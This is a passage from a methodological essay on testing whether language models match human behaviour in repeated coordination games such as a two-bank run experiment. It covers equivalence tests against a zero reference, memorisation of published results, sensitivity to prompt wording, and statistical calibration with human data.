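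GPT-4 chose its own favourite option in every round instead of taking turns, so the two players matched only half the time. A match on its favourite paid GPT-4 10 points and a match on the other option paid it 7, so it averaged 5 points a round, when taking turns would have earned it 8.5. Changing the option names, their order, the currency or the story made no difference. Changing the payoffs changed which option GPT-4 preferred, but it still never alternated.

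The researchers then tested whether GPT-4 could detect the pattern. When asked to predict the program's next choice, it was right from the fifth round on, and when it predicted the same game as an outside observer, it was right from the third. GPT-4 could therefore predict the alternation but did not use the prediction when choosing. When prompted to predict the program's move before each choice, GPT-4 began to alternate in the fifth round and matched the program in 80% of rounds.

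Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play against GPT-4, some with the ordinary prompt and some with the version that predicted the other player's move first. People coordinated with the second version more often, earned more points with it and were more likely to believe that it was human. But no two people played each other, so the study does not show how often or how soon human pairs start taking turns under these payoffs. We can therefore say that the new prompt made GPT-4 a better partner, but not how closely its behaviour matched people's. Even if a model takes turns, it might be reproducing a convention from its training text.

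The preprint *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) set the temperature to 0, which returns the most likely answer every time, so its results provide little information about variation between players. GPT-4 and the four other models in the published study date from 2022 and 2023, so current models may not show the same failure to alternate.

### High effort in weakest-link games

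In the minimum-effort game, also called the weakest-link game, large human groups usually slide towards the lowest effort. Models behaved very differently in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026), which tested 41 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Ten copies of a model, divided into two groups of five, each chose an effort from 0 to 10 in each of five rounds. Each copy earned twice the lowest effort among all ten, minus its own effort.

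The best outcome is for everyone to choose an effort of 10, and average effort was within 20% of that in 64% of cases. Some of the smallest models chose 10 almost every time, while three larger models (OLMo 3.1 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4) averaged between 6.1 and 9.5.

Kumar and colleagues compare these results with a human average of about 3 to 4, which they did not measure in their own game. They cite van Huyck and colleagues' 1990 experiment and a later survey of the literature. The 1990 experiment had similar incentives, since raising the group's minimum effort by one step paid twice what a step of effort cost. But its main treatment used larger, undivided groups and efforts from 1 to 7, so a 4 in that experiment is the midpoint and corresponds to 5 on the models' scale.

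The human average of 3 to 4 also can't be from the end of that experiment. By the tenth round, 72% of the students chose an effort of 1, so the average would have been below 2.7 even if all the others had chosen 7. The figure must therefore come from earlier rounds or other experiments. The models' figures are averages over all five rounds, so they don't show whether effort was falling.

The prompt may have raised the models' efforts, because it stated that everyone would do best if all players chose 10. Kumar and colleagues also tried a version without that sentence and found that the wording made almost no difference, but they pooled six games in that comparison, so they could have missed a change in the weakest-link game alone.

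Average effort is also a poor measure of success in this game. If nine players choose 10 and one chooses 0, the average is 9, which seems close to the best outcome. But the lowest effort is 0, so the nine players each lose 10 points. A comparison with people should therefore include the group's minimum in every round. The gap between most of these models and people in large groups is probably real, because the students in van Huyck and colleagues' experiments ended near the bottom of the scale and many of the models stayed near the top. The size of the gap won't be known until someone tests both under the same rules.

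### A matching group with different members

A model can also match how a group's behaviour changes over the rounds without matching how its individual members behave. The clearest example comes from a prisoner's dilemma, which is not a coordination game. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used language models to repeat an experiment in which hundreds of people played with their neighbours on a network. They tried nine open models and chose a version of Llama 4 because its overall cooperation was closest to people's.

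The model's cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as people's had. On a regular grid where players had four neighbours on average, the model cooperated 29% of the time and people 37%. Cooperation rates varied much more among people, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, than among the model's players, with 7. After one of the model's players had defected, the relationship between its neighbours' cooperation and its next choice was the opposite of that found in people.

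Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also compared people with imaginary players who cooperated at random, all at the average human rate. On a less regular network, where some players had many more neighbours than others, these random players reproduced the differences between individuals better than the model did. The researchers had picked the model for its overall cooperation, not its individual behaviour, so its failure to match individuals is more informative than its match with the group's path.

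Anyone simulating an intervention needs to know whether the model reacts to new information as people do. Suppose a bank tries to calm depositors by publishing how many people have stayed. The effect depends on how each depositor reacts to that number, so a model with the wrong reactions could predict the effect badly even if its withdrawal rate had matched the human rate in earlier rounds.

### Four levels of comparison

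A researcher testing a model on a repeated coordination game should compare it with people at four levels. In the two-bank experiment they are:

| Level | What to measure | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Individual rules | How a player's next choice depends on the last round's withdrawals | Odds of withdrawing from the Square Bank 2.2 times as high after a 20-point rise |
| Switching rates | Share of players who change their choice from one round to the next | Requires the individual records |
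| Group paths | Share choosing each option in each round, group by group | Charts for all 48 groups |
| Final outcomes | How many groups converge, and on which strategy | 8 of 16 under low risk, 9 of 16 under medium, none under high |

To test individual rules, the researcher can show the model a history that a real subject saw and ask for the next choice. Because the history is the same, any difference from people's choices comes from the model's reaction. Shapira and colleagues tested models this way, so their results for repeated games do not show where a group of models would end up. To find out, the researcher has to let twelve copies play all 50 rounds together, so that each copy reacts to the others' choices and errors can build up.

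Each group's path needs its own chart because different outcomes can produce the same average. The average is 50% waiting if half of the groups end with everyone waiting and half with everyone withdrawing, but also if every group stays evenly divided.

Final outcomes are the easiest to compare but give the least precise test, because each group supplies only one result. Of the 16 low-risk human groups, 8 converged, so the 95% confidence interval for the human rate is about 25% to 75%. None of the high-risk groups converged, which gives an interval of 0% to about 21%. A model whose groups converged 30% of the time under low risk and 20% under high risk would fit both intervals, even though it barely responded to the difference in risk.

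## Deciding what agreement with one experiment shows

When a model's choices agree with people's, the researcher should ask what else would have produced the same agreement. A simulation that ignores the treatment, or a simple rule, might have matched people's choices just as well. The model's training text may also have included the experiment or the theory behind it.

### Equivalence tests and the zero reference

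Small experiments rarely find significant differences, so failing to find one between a model and people does not show that they agree. An equivalence test requires evidence of agreement. The researcher first sets a margin δ, the largest difference that would be harmless for the intended use. The model passes only if the data rule out any larger difference.

Let b be the human effect, such as the rise in withdrawals between low and high risk. Let E be the simulated effect minus b, with standard error SE_E. The usual test passes the model if the 90% confidence interval for E lies entirely between −δ and δ, which means that

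|E| + 1.645 × SE_E < δ.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, ask how much a pass is worth. They compare the model with a zero reference, an imaginary simulation whose effect is always exactly zero. Its error is −b, and all of its uncertainty comes from the human data, so it passes if

|b| + 1.645 × SE_H < δ,

where SE_H is the standard error of the human effect. The left-hand side is the zero-reference threshold. It contains nothing about the model, so a researcher can calculate it before running one. If the threshold is below the margin, a model can pass without responding to the treatment at all.

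The human data also limit how small the margin can be. If the simulated effect has standard error SE_Δ and the two samples are independent, then

SE_E = √(SE_Δ² + SE_H²).

More draws from the model reduce SE_Δ but not SE_H, so no model can pass at a margin below 1.645 × SE_H, which Shao and colleagues call the precision floor. At margins between this floor and the zero-reference threshold, a good simulation can pass while the zero reference fails, in which case the simulation "separates" from the zero reference. This range is exactly |b| wide, so an experiment with a tiny effect can hardly ever show whether a model responds.

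### What GPT-4's passes were worth

Shao and colleagues applied this check to an archive of GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments in the United States. They used the 156 comparisons between treatments that the original researchers had singled out, with a margin of 0.20 standard deviations. GPT-4 passed on 58 comparisons, and the zero reference also passed on 42 of those 58 (72%).

| | Zero reference passes | Zero reference fails | Total |
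|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 passes | 42 | 16 | 58 |
| GPT-4 fails | 30 | 68 | 98 |
| Total | 72 | 84 | 156 |

The evidence that GPT-4 responded to the treatments is the 16 comparisons where it passed and the zero reference failed. A simulation with no true effect, but with as much random noise as GPT-4's predictions, would have produced only 1.58 such comparisons on average. The total of 58 passes is no evidence of a response, because the same simulation would have passed on 61.4 comparisons on average.

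GPT-4's predictions also had a correlation of 0.81 with the human effects. The correlation could be this high despite so few passes because it ignores scale. When Shao and colleagues multiplied the predictions by a common factor estimated from the other experiments, the passes rose from 58 to 76. GPT-4 was evidently better at ranking the effects than at predicting their size. The analysis is exploratory, and the researchers chose the margin after GPT-4 had made its predictions, but the 16 separations exceed 1.58 by so much that this matters little.

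A second part of the study shows that a pass can be weak evidence when the human effect is close to zero. In one experiment, telling people that most Americans favour action on global warming changed their intention to speak up by 0.007 standard deviations. The responses of two open models, Qwen and Gemma, shifted slightly in the opposite direction, but both models still passed at a margin of 0.10. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also passed. However, the message changed people's beliefs about social norms by 0.351 standard deviations, while Sonnet's answers about those norms changed by only 0.065.

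### The check applied to the two-bank experiment

The first-round counts from the two-bank experiment, with about 190 subjects at each risk level, are enough to run the check. Withdrawals rose from 15 of 189 subjects under low risk to 41 of 191 under high risk, or by 13.5 percentage points. The standard error is

√(0.079 × 0.921 / 189 + 0.215 × 0.785 / 191) = 0.036,

or 3.6 points. The same steps give the other rows, all in percentage points:

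| Human change | Size | Standard error | Precision floor | Zero-reference threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawals, low to high risk | +13.5 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 19.4 |
| Withdrawals, low to medium risk | +5.2 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 10.4 |
| Round Bank's share, low to high risk | −1.0 | 5.1 | 8.4 | 9.5 |

For the change in withdrawals between low and high risk, the zero reference passes at a margin of 20 points and fails at 10. A 20-point margin would therefore accept a model that ignored risk completely, even though 20 points may sound strict enough for a simulation. A pass at 10 points is evidence that the model responds to risk. With 1,000 draws at each risk level, the model's withdrawals would have to rise by between about 10 and 17 points to pass, and an unresponsive model would practically never do that by chance.

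With a margin of 10 points, though, even a model whose true response was identical to people's would fail about one time in three, because the human estimate is so uncertain. With a margin of 5 points, no model could pass, and making a pass possible would take more than 260 subjects per risk level.

The Vancouver students would also fail at a margin of 10 points if we treated them as a simulation of the Amsterdam students. Withdrawals rose by 9.5 points in Amsterdam and 17.6 in Vancouver, and the Vancouver students pass only at margins above 19.8 points. With so few subjects in each city, they would have needed a margin of at least 11.7 points even if the two rises had been identical. A model that fails at 10 points may therefore simulate these students no worse than other students do.

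The rise between low and medium risk is a trap. The zero reference fails at 10 points, but only just, and mainly because the data are imprecise. Suppose a model withdraws 10% of the time whatever the risk, and the researcher draws 1,000 answers at each level. By chance alone, this model would pass at 10 points, and so separate from the zero reference, about 26% of the time. Shao and colleagues give a formula for the largest margin at which separation is a proper 5% test of whether the model responds:

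|b| + 1.645 × (SE_E − SE_Δ).

For this model it comes to 8.6 points between low and medium risk and 17.6 between low and high risk. The low-versus-high comparison is much better to register in advance.

Bank choice is different because people hardly changed which bank they chose. The zero reference passes even at 10 points, so a pass can't show that the model responds to anything. A failure would still show that the model responded in a way that people did not, such as with a large shift towards the safer bank.

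Outcomes for whole groups have far higher floors. Shao and colleagues examined a group discussion experiment with 70 groups in each treatment, where the floor was 1.33 facts mentioned, almost half the human effect of 2.9. In the two-bank experiment, 8 of 16 low-risk groups converged and none of the 16 high-risk groups did. The standard error of that 50-point difference is at least 12.5 points, so the floor is at least 21 points.

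### Simple rules that match the human shares

The same doubt applies to whole distributions of choices. A rule that never withdraws and splits its deposits evenly between the banks has a total variation distance of 0.08 from the low-risk subjects, the same as the earlier imaginary model that never withdrew.

A researcher might judge whether that distance is small by splitting the human subjects into two random halves and measuring the distance between them. For the low-risk subjects, this also averages 0.08, so by this standard the rule matches the subjects as closely as one half matches the other.

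| Total variation distance | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never withdraws, splits evenly, against people | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Same mixture at every risk level, against people | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Two random halves of the subjects (average) | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Amsterdam against Vancouver | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

Comparing halves of the sample is too lenient a test, because each half contains only about 95 people and both are noisy. A rule with exactly the right probabilities would typically be about 0.04 from the full low-risk sample, and the rule that never withdraws is twice as far away. Under high risk, the rule that never withdraws is 0.21 from the sample, so it is clearly wrong. This is a good reason to test a model on the treatment where people most often do what a sensible model leaves out.

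The simulation in the second row of the table is more troubling. It pools the human choices from all three risk levels and plays that one mixture at every level. Although it ignores risk, it stays within 0.07 of people at each level, closer than one half of the subjects is to the other. It has an unfair advantage because it was built from the data, but a language model could arrive at a similar mixture by luck. Small distances at every risk level therefore don't establish that a model responds to risk. To establish that, the researcher has to test the change in withdrawals across risk levels.

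### What a model may already know

Even if a model passes at 10 points and its distances are small, the match could come from its training text. That text might have included the results of this experiment, the theory, or the general lesson that depositors flee fragile banks. Or the model might identify the prompt as an experiment and give the answer that such experiments usually produce.

The working paper by Arifovic and colleagues has been public since May 2023, before OpenAI released gpt-4.1-mini. It reports that about half of the subjects chose the riskier bank at every risk level, and that high risk led to more withdrawals. A model repeating these results wouldn't change its choice of bank as risk changed, so the shift towards the Square Bank that Rajan and Ruaño report is evidence against simple recall. The rise in withdrawals isn't evidence either way, because a model could have learned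 from newspapers that depositors run from weak banks.

Models can often infer what a study is about from its instructions. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), in a version updated in September 2026, gave six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the instructions from 576 simulation studies and asked them to infer what each study was about. The models were right in 65.2% of cases. For coordination games the figure was about 63%, but this came from only eight studies, some of which had not published usable prompts. An earlier pilot with older models found 50.8%, and the paper interprets the increase as a sign that the problem grows as models improve. However, the pilot covered a different and much smaller set of studies, which may explain some of the increase.

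People also bring outside knowledge to the laboratory. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, cite a 1991 finding that economics students were more likely than others to reach equilibrium outcomes in coordination games. In the two-bank experiment, 46% of the subjects studied economics or business economics, so knowing some game theory does not obviously make a model less like them. But if the model has learned the subjects' choices from its training data, matching those choices is no evidence of how well it would match people's choices in a game with unpublished results.

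### Recall probes and publication dates

The simplest test for memorised results is to ask the model whether it recalls the paper. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 this way on 180 papers. The model reported recalling 14 of them, but when asked for the size of the main effect, it never came within 0.20 standard deviations of the published figure. Similarly, Shao and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised one of their two social-norm experiments in all 20 queries, but in their formal test it never reproduced the true share of Americans that the experiment had told its subjects about.

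A model's failure to recall published results when asked is only weak evidence that they don't influence its answers. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) asked GPT-4o 30 times for each of a set of published average ratings, and its answers had a correlation of only 0.21 with the real ones. The paper concludes that memorisation was probably not a problem, but warns that results a model fails to produce on request may still have been in its training data and may influence its answers to other prompts.

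A successful probe can also mislead, because a model can guess correctly without having memorized the experiment. If it answers "about half" when asked what share of subjects chose the riskier of two banks, it may be recalling the result or making a reasonable guess. The probe should also include questions about details that nobody could guess, such as the number of subjects (574) or the names of the banks.

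Publication dates offer another check for memorization. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) found that a version of GPT-4o whose training data ended in October 2023 was more accurate on papers from 2024 than on those from any other year. If it had relied on memory, it should have done worse on the 2024 papers. But economists circulate papers long before journals print them. The two-bank experiment appeared in a journal in 2024, so it would count as unseen by this method, even though anyone could have downloaded the full results in 2023.

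Unpublished studies avoid that problem. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes an earlier analysis by the team behind the GPT-4 archive. GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.85 with the average effects in a set of preregistered survey experiments. The correlation was similarly high for a database of unpublished studies that could not have been in its training data. This is the best evidence here that a model can predict human responses it has not read about, but it comes from survey experiments, where respondents don't have to anticipate one another.

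### The dispute over emergent conventions

In 2025 two groups of researchers argued over whether knowledge of this kind can explain how models behave in a coordination game. The argument began with *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), in which many copies of a model played a naming game. In each round the software paired two copies at random, and each chose a word from a list. They gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The copies saw only their own recent rounds, but whole populations still came to use a single word, as groups of people do in similar experiments.

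Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models might be reproducing their training data. They showed the game's rules to 14 models and asked whether these resembled anything in social science, what to do after a successful match, and how the game would end. Most of the models identified a coordination game and advised repeating the word that had worked. Many, though not as many, predicted that everyone would converge. On this view, the experiment can't distinguish a population that discovers a convention from one that reproduces a convention from its training data, because the results would be the same. Disguising the game with strange symbols would probably not help, because its structure would still be recognisable. They wrote that one solution would be to invent a completely new game, though it would have to model some human behaviour worth studying. They also named techniques for examining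 a model's internal workings, or for measuring how predictable a prompt is to the model, but left open whether these would help. They thought the problem looked intractable without strict control over the training data.

They also complained that after a match, the software made both copies delete every word except the matching one from their lists, which by itself makes later matches more likely.

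Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that dropping the other words is a standard part of the naming game, for both people and machines, and that it helps a pair to agree but doesn't explain how a population does. Their main point about leakage was that the models had recognised a game with one other player, not a population. When asked which of the two they faced, all the models they tested said one player. Sticking with the first word that works is good advice for a pair but would be harmful in a population, because different pairs start with different words and would never reach a common one if everyone stuck to their first success.

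They also pointed to results that would not be expected if the models were following a remembered script. A small group of copies that always used a rival word could overturn an established convention. Some populations of Llama 3.1 70B abandoned a convention without any such group. Copies that showed no preference in their first round still settled on some words more often than others after interacting.

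The reply makes it unlikely that the models were repeating a memorized outcome. A player who knows that coordination games converge still doesn't know which word to choose, and the copies clearly responded to the choices they encountered. The reply is less convincing against a milder version of the objection, because a model that had learned from textbooks to choose whatever its recent partners chose would also follow a changing majority and give in to a stubborn minority. Whether to call that leakage is partly a question of definition, since people learn the same rule from experience. The reply was also not mainly meant to show that the models behave like people. Flint Ashery and colleagues themselves describe some of the behaviour, such as the collective preference for certain words, as peculiar to language models.

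*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes a follow-up study in which Flint and colleagues simulated very large populations using word preferences extracted from four models. Above a certain population size, every population that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size ranged from two players to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the pair of words. When a model's preferences fix the outcome in advance, repeated runs reveal nothing about how conventions form among people.

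### Changing the payoffs

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve small open models after changing the game's payoffs so that the familiar result was no longer rewarded. Neither side of the dispute had altered the game to test the models.

The clearest case is the ultimatum game, played for 100 points. Rejecting an offer normally earns nothing, yet people often reject offers below about a third. In the altered version, rejecting an offer earned 40 points, so a sensible player should reject anything lower. Of the twelve models, only a small version of DeepSeek-R1 did this consistently, and it was the only one trained to reason. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which looks like the human threshold carried over to a game where using it loses points. But three models had no threshold,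 and one of them always accepted 10 points over a guaranteed 40. If a model's choices don't reflect the new payoffs, it may be reproducing memorized play, or it may not be using payoffs at all.

Bin Tareaf found that six models agreed almost at once in the naming game. In the five whose records survived, all of the first twenty pairs matched, always on the first name in the list. When the researcher gave each copy the names in a different order, the five needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50, the earliest point at which the software could register a convention, but still ended on a common name. The original agreement therefore came partly from the order of the list and partly from a shared bias toward certain names, although it had looked like a memorised ending. A classical simulation without that bias needed about 2,076 interactions.

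Another version paid the copies to choose different names. Bin Tareaf reports that this did not reverse the tendency to form conventions, and takes the result as a sign that the finding is robust. That reading is hard to accept, because players who keep matching when they are paid to differ are not responding to the incentive that was supposed to explain their matching.

A model's ability to name the game it was playing did not predict how it behaved under any of the altered payoffs, which suggests that the recognition questions in the 2025 dispute measured something of limited relevance.

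A researcher could similarly alter the two-bank game by guaranteeing at least 80 points to anyone who waits. Withdrawing never earns more than 75, so waiting would be better whatever the others did, and a model that responds to the payoffs should never withdraw, whatever the risk level. If its withdrawals still rose with risk, it would be following a story about bank runs. A few withdrawals would not count against the model, since some students would probably withdraw too, though nobody has run this version with people to find out how many. A model that never withdrew in the new version could still have drawn on the published results when it played the original game.

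## Extending the conclusion to other games and to simulations

Researchers who test a language model against an experiment already have the human data for that experiment. They usually want to use the model somewhere else, in a setting where nobody has tested people. Suppose a model's withdrawals in the two-bank experiment rose with risk about as much as people's did, and a researcher now wants it to play the depositors in a simulated bank run. Even if the original match is genuine, the researcher needs five further premises:

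- The new game resembles the old one in whatever respects made the model match.
- The new people choose as the old subjects did, or the model picks up the difference.
- The new prompt does not shift the model's choices in ways that the new situation would not shift people's.
- The researcher keeps the same model, or replaces it with one that behaves the same way.
- Small errors stay small when the simulated depositors react to one another.

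A match in one experiment leaves all five open, and each can fail while the others hold.

### From one game to another

Economists have the same problem with their own models. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) measured how well predictions carry over between 44 groups of subjects from 14 papers. The subjects had named the sure sum of money they considered as good as a given lottery. The researchers fitted each prediction method to one group, tested it on another, and divided its error by the smallest error any method achieved when fitted directly to the second group. A ratio of 1 means that the transferred method predicted as well as the best method fitted directly.

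The middle 90% of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory, a standard economic model of risky choice, and from 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest, a much more flexible machine-learning method. Yet the random forest had predicted slightly better than the economic models within most groups. The difference between the two methods disappeared when Andrews and colleagues looked only at groups that had faced the same lotteries, so the random forest's predictions had carried over to new people but not to new lotteries.

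These ratios do not apply directly to an untuned language model, because nobody fits it to a group of subjects, and Liang notes that economists still need more evidence on how general the result is. Still, the result suggests that a second test could be more revealing if it used new payoffs rather than new subjects, since a model that matches students in Amsterdam may easily match students elsewhere who face the same payoffs.

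Under the same framework, a single experiment guarantees little about the next. Suppose a researcher tests one model, with one fixed method of writing prompts, on n experiments, and the next experiment comes from the same pool. Each of the n + 1 experiments is equally likely to produce the largest error, so the chance that the new error exceeds all the earlier ones is at most 1/(n + 1). This bound is 1/2 after one experiment and falls to 5% after 19.

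Andrews and colleagues also allow the new experiment to come from a somewhat different pool. If some kinds of experiment could be twice or half as common there, 19 experiments give about 83% confidence, down from 95%, that the new error will stay within the range already seen.

What counts as one case depends on what the researcher wants to predict. The three risk levels of the two-bank game are three cases for predicting a fourth risk level, but only one case for predicting a different game. A run on a real bank does not come from the pool of laboratory games, so no number of laboratory matches would justify applying the formula to it.

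### What fifteen comparisons add up to

The published literature doesn't supply the 19 experiments. The fifteen studies reviewed in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* used different models, prompts and games, so a researcher can't treat them as repeated tests of one method. Two of the fifteen had no human subjects. The review could verify only one pair of model and human cooperation rates, from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%.

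The review does find the direction of the differences "strikingly consistent", with models fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. I find this less impressive than it sounds, because these tendencies can be opposites, and counting either as confirmation makes consistency easy to find. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players defect in equilibrium, so a model that cooperates more than people do is further from equilibrium than they are.

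The review contains very little evidence on coordination games. It lists four studies under that heading, but two concern the beauty contest and one a simulated market. The fourth is Akata and colleagues' work on the battle of the sexes. According to the review, the models did worse than people in that game, although no two people played each other in the study. The only stag hunt in the table is in one of the studies without human subjects, so the review contains no direct comparison of models' and people's choices in a stag hunt or a bank run.

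Its theory does not fill the gap either. It proposes that people choose the classical solution of a game plus a correction for their limited ability to compute, whereas models retrieve the classical solution from their training text. Since a stag hunt has two stable solutions, the theory cannot predict a model's choice there without a rule for selecting one.

### From one prompt or model to another

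Bin Tareaf measured how much results depend on the prompt and the model, using a benchmark that covers twelve open models and 9,115 runs in five environments: a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game with punishment, a set of bargaining games, the 11–20 game and the naming game.

Bin Tareaf changed one feature at a time. Behaviour changed significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons when the same information was presented differently, for instance by listing the two actions in the opposite order or laying out a character description as a table. It changed in 56 of 111 comparisons when the content or design was altered, for instance by making the players selfish, asking for step-by-step reasoning or shortening their memory. Each altered version had at most ten runs per model, so the 63 presentation comparisons without a significant change do not show that presentation has no effect.

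Some layout changes had large effects. Swapping the order of the two actions lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points and Llama 3.1's by 40. In the naming game, Phi-3 formed a convention in 90% of runs when its character description was a sentence and in none when the description was a table. One design change, asking the model to reason step by step, cut Qwen3-8B's cooperation by 99 points. A researcher turning a laboratory prompt into a simulation prompt might well change the layout or design in these ways without expecting any effect.

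The models also differed from one another about as much as they possibly could:

| | Range across models | Human benchmark | Models that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, repeated prisoner's dilemma | 0–100% | 20–50% | 0 of 12 |
| Public goods, first-round contribution | 15–100% | 50% | 8 of 11 |
| Public goods, last-round contribution | 0–100% | 15% | 0 of 11 |
| Ultimatum game, share offered | 20–60% | 40% | 1 of 12 |
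| Naming game, runs that formed a convention | 0–100% | 100% | 10 of 12 in most runs |

For contributions, a model matched people if it passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. Eight of the eleven models passed in the first round, but a program that always contributed half would have passed too. Half is an obvious amount to give, and two of the eight gave exactly half on average in every run. By the last round, people's contributions had fallen to 15%, and no model was close. Only one model reduced its contributions at all.

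A researcher also could not assume that a newer version of a model would behave like the old one. Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7% of prisoner's dilemma rounds, while Qwen2.5-7B, from the same developer and about the same size, cooperated in all of them. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models came closer to people in the 11–20 game. In the last round of the public goods game, however, the 4-billion-parameter model contributed everything and the 32-billion-parameter model contributed nothing, with the human figure in between.

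Bin Tareaf grades findings as exploratory, robust or transferable. None was graded transferable, which requires a finding to hold under the changes in wording and design, match the human level and arise in the same way as it does among people. But all twelve models in the benchmark are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and only its naming game is a coordination game, so it can't show how far the largest current models would differ in a bank run.

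### Validating first and simulating afterwards

Austin Kozlowski and James Evans argued in 2025 for extrapolating anyway. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe the proposal as validating a model where human data exist and then simulating where they do not. A substitute for people is most useful where people are unavailable. Kozlowski and Evans mention hard-to-reach populations, questionnaires too long for most people to finish, past attitudes, and experiments that would now be unethical. A bank run fits the last group, since no researcher could start one at a real bank to see what depositors do.

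These are also the cases where a failure would be hardest to notice. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) points out that for hard-to-reach populations, the shortage of human data that makes simulation attractive also makes its accuracy hard to check. There is some evidence that models do worse in unfamiliar settings. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments where the share of main effects that models reproduced fell from 77% to 42% for socially sensitive topics such as race and gender.

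Hullman and colleagues call validate-then-simulate a heuristic approach because it relies on a judgement that models resemble people closely enough and offers no statistical guarantee. They report that researchers seldom test that judgement rigorously. In one review of 53 studies comparing models with people, only one study had tested a model on new scenarios.

In the replication of 156 experiments, models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among people. If a single model had both rates, a significant simulated effect would be no evidence that people show the effect.

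Hullman and colleagues take from work by Ludwig and co-authors two conditions under which a researcher could safely replace people with a model and make no correction. First, the model's training text must contain none of the scenarios from the population of interest. Otherwise, its accuracy on the tested scenarios may overstate its accuracy on the rest. Second, the model's errors must leave the quantity under study unchanged, which can fail to hold even for a model that is right on average.

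In the two-bank experiment, for example, 8% of people withdrew under low risk and 21% under high risk. A model that predicted 5% and 24% would have an average error of zero, and each figure would be off by only 3 points, but it would put the effect of risk at 19 points instead of 13. Hullman and colleagues observe that a researcher who could be confident there was no such distortion would hardly need the model.

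A researcher can partly get around the first condition by defining a finite set of scenarios, collecting human data for a random sample of them, and estimating the model's accuracy over the whole set from that sample. For the two-bank game, the set might be every combination of ten long-term returns and ten early-sale values. The estimate applies only to that set, but it is valid even if the model has memorised some of the scenarios, because the sample represents the whole set.

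Hullman and colleagues think uncorrected simulations are better suited to exploration. A researcher can simulate many possible experiments and run only the most promising ones with people, which reverses Kozlowski and Evans's order. The model's mistakes then waste money and time but do not end up as findings about people. The savings are still uncertain. In one study Hullman and colleagues describe, a model correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and the two failures were among the smaller effects. Researchers most need help with small effects, because detecting them in people takes the largest samples.

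### Correcting a model with some human data

Hullman and colleagues recommend statistical calibration for confirmatory research, which tests a specific claim about people. The researcher collects some human choices in the setting of interest, measures the model's errors against them, and uses those errors to correct an estimate based on both the human and model choices.

| Approach | Human data | Main assumption | Suited to |
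|---|---|---|---|
| Validate, then simulate | From a related setting | The resemblance carries over | Exploration |
| Simulate, then validate | Collected afterwards, for the best candidates | The model ranks candidates better than chance | Choosing what to test |
| Statistical calibration | A sample from the setting of interest | The sample represents the target population | Confirmation |

One method of calibration is prediction-powered inference. To estimate an average, the researcher needs human choices, the model's predictions for those same people, and its predictions for a much larger set of cases drawn in the same way. The estimate is

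human average − λ × (average prediction for the people tested − average prediction for the larger set),

where λ is a number, often between 0 and 1, that reflects how informative the predictions are.

Suppose a researcher has a large set of two-bank games with different payoffs and wants to know the average withdrawal rate across the set. A hundred people each play one game, chosen at random, and 18% withdraw. The model's predictions average 12% for those hundred games and 15% for 10,000 other games from the set. The hundred people seem to have drawn games that were slightly safer than average, so 18% is probably a little low. If λ is 1, the corrected estimate is 18 − (12 − 15), or 21%.

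The model's prediction for withdrawals among the people tested was 6 percentage points too low, but this error does not bias the estimate, because the model affects the estimate only through the difference between its two averages. A model with averages of 32% and 35% would have given the same estimate.

The researcher gains precision, by an amount that depends on the correlation ρ between the model's predictions and individual people's choices. With a very large set of predictions and the best value of λ, n people provide as much information as n/(1 − ρ²) people would without the model. At a correlation of 0.5, the hundred people provide as much information as 133 would, and the standard error falls from 3.8 percentage points to 3.3. Doubling the effective sample would require a correlation of about 0.71.

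So far the gains have been modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Broska and co-authors that combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. The combined data were at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions alone, which is roughly what the formula gives for a correlation of 0.35. Another study added predictions to 100 survey responses and gained at most 14%.

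The gain would be zero for the original two-bank experiment. Everyone at a given risk level read the same instructions, so a zero-shot prompt is the same for all of them, and the model's answers can't indicate which subjects withdrew. The correlation within each risk level is zero, so the best λ is zero and the estimate is the human average. The method can help only if the prompt includes something that differs between subjects and predicts their choices. Varied payoffs would qualify, but age and gender probably would not, because such details improved predictions so little in the studies of personas.

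Unlike validate-then-simulate, calibration also needs enough human data from the setting of interest to estimate the model's errors reliably. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with that many human subjects would be just as happy using their data alone. More importantly for simulations, calibration improves an estimate for a population that the researcher has already sampled, so it can't extend a result from a laboratory game to a bank run for which there are no data on human choices.

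### The tested prompt and the deployed prompt

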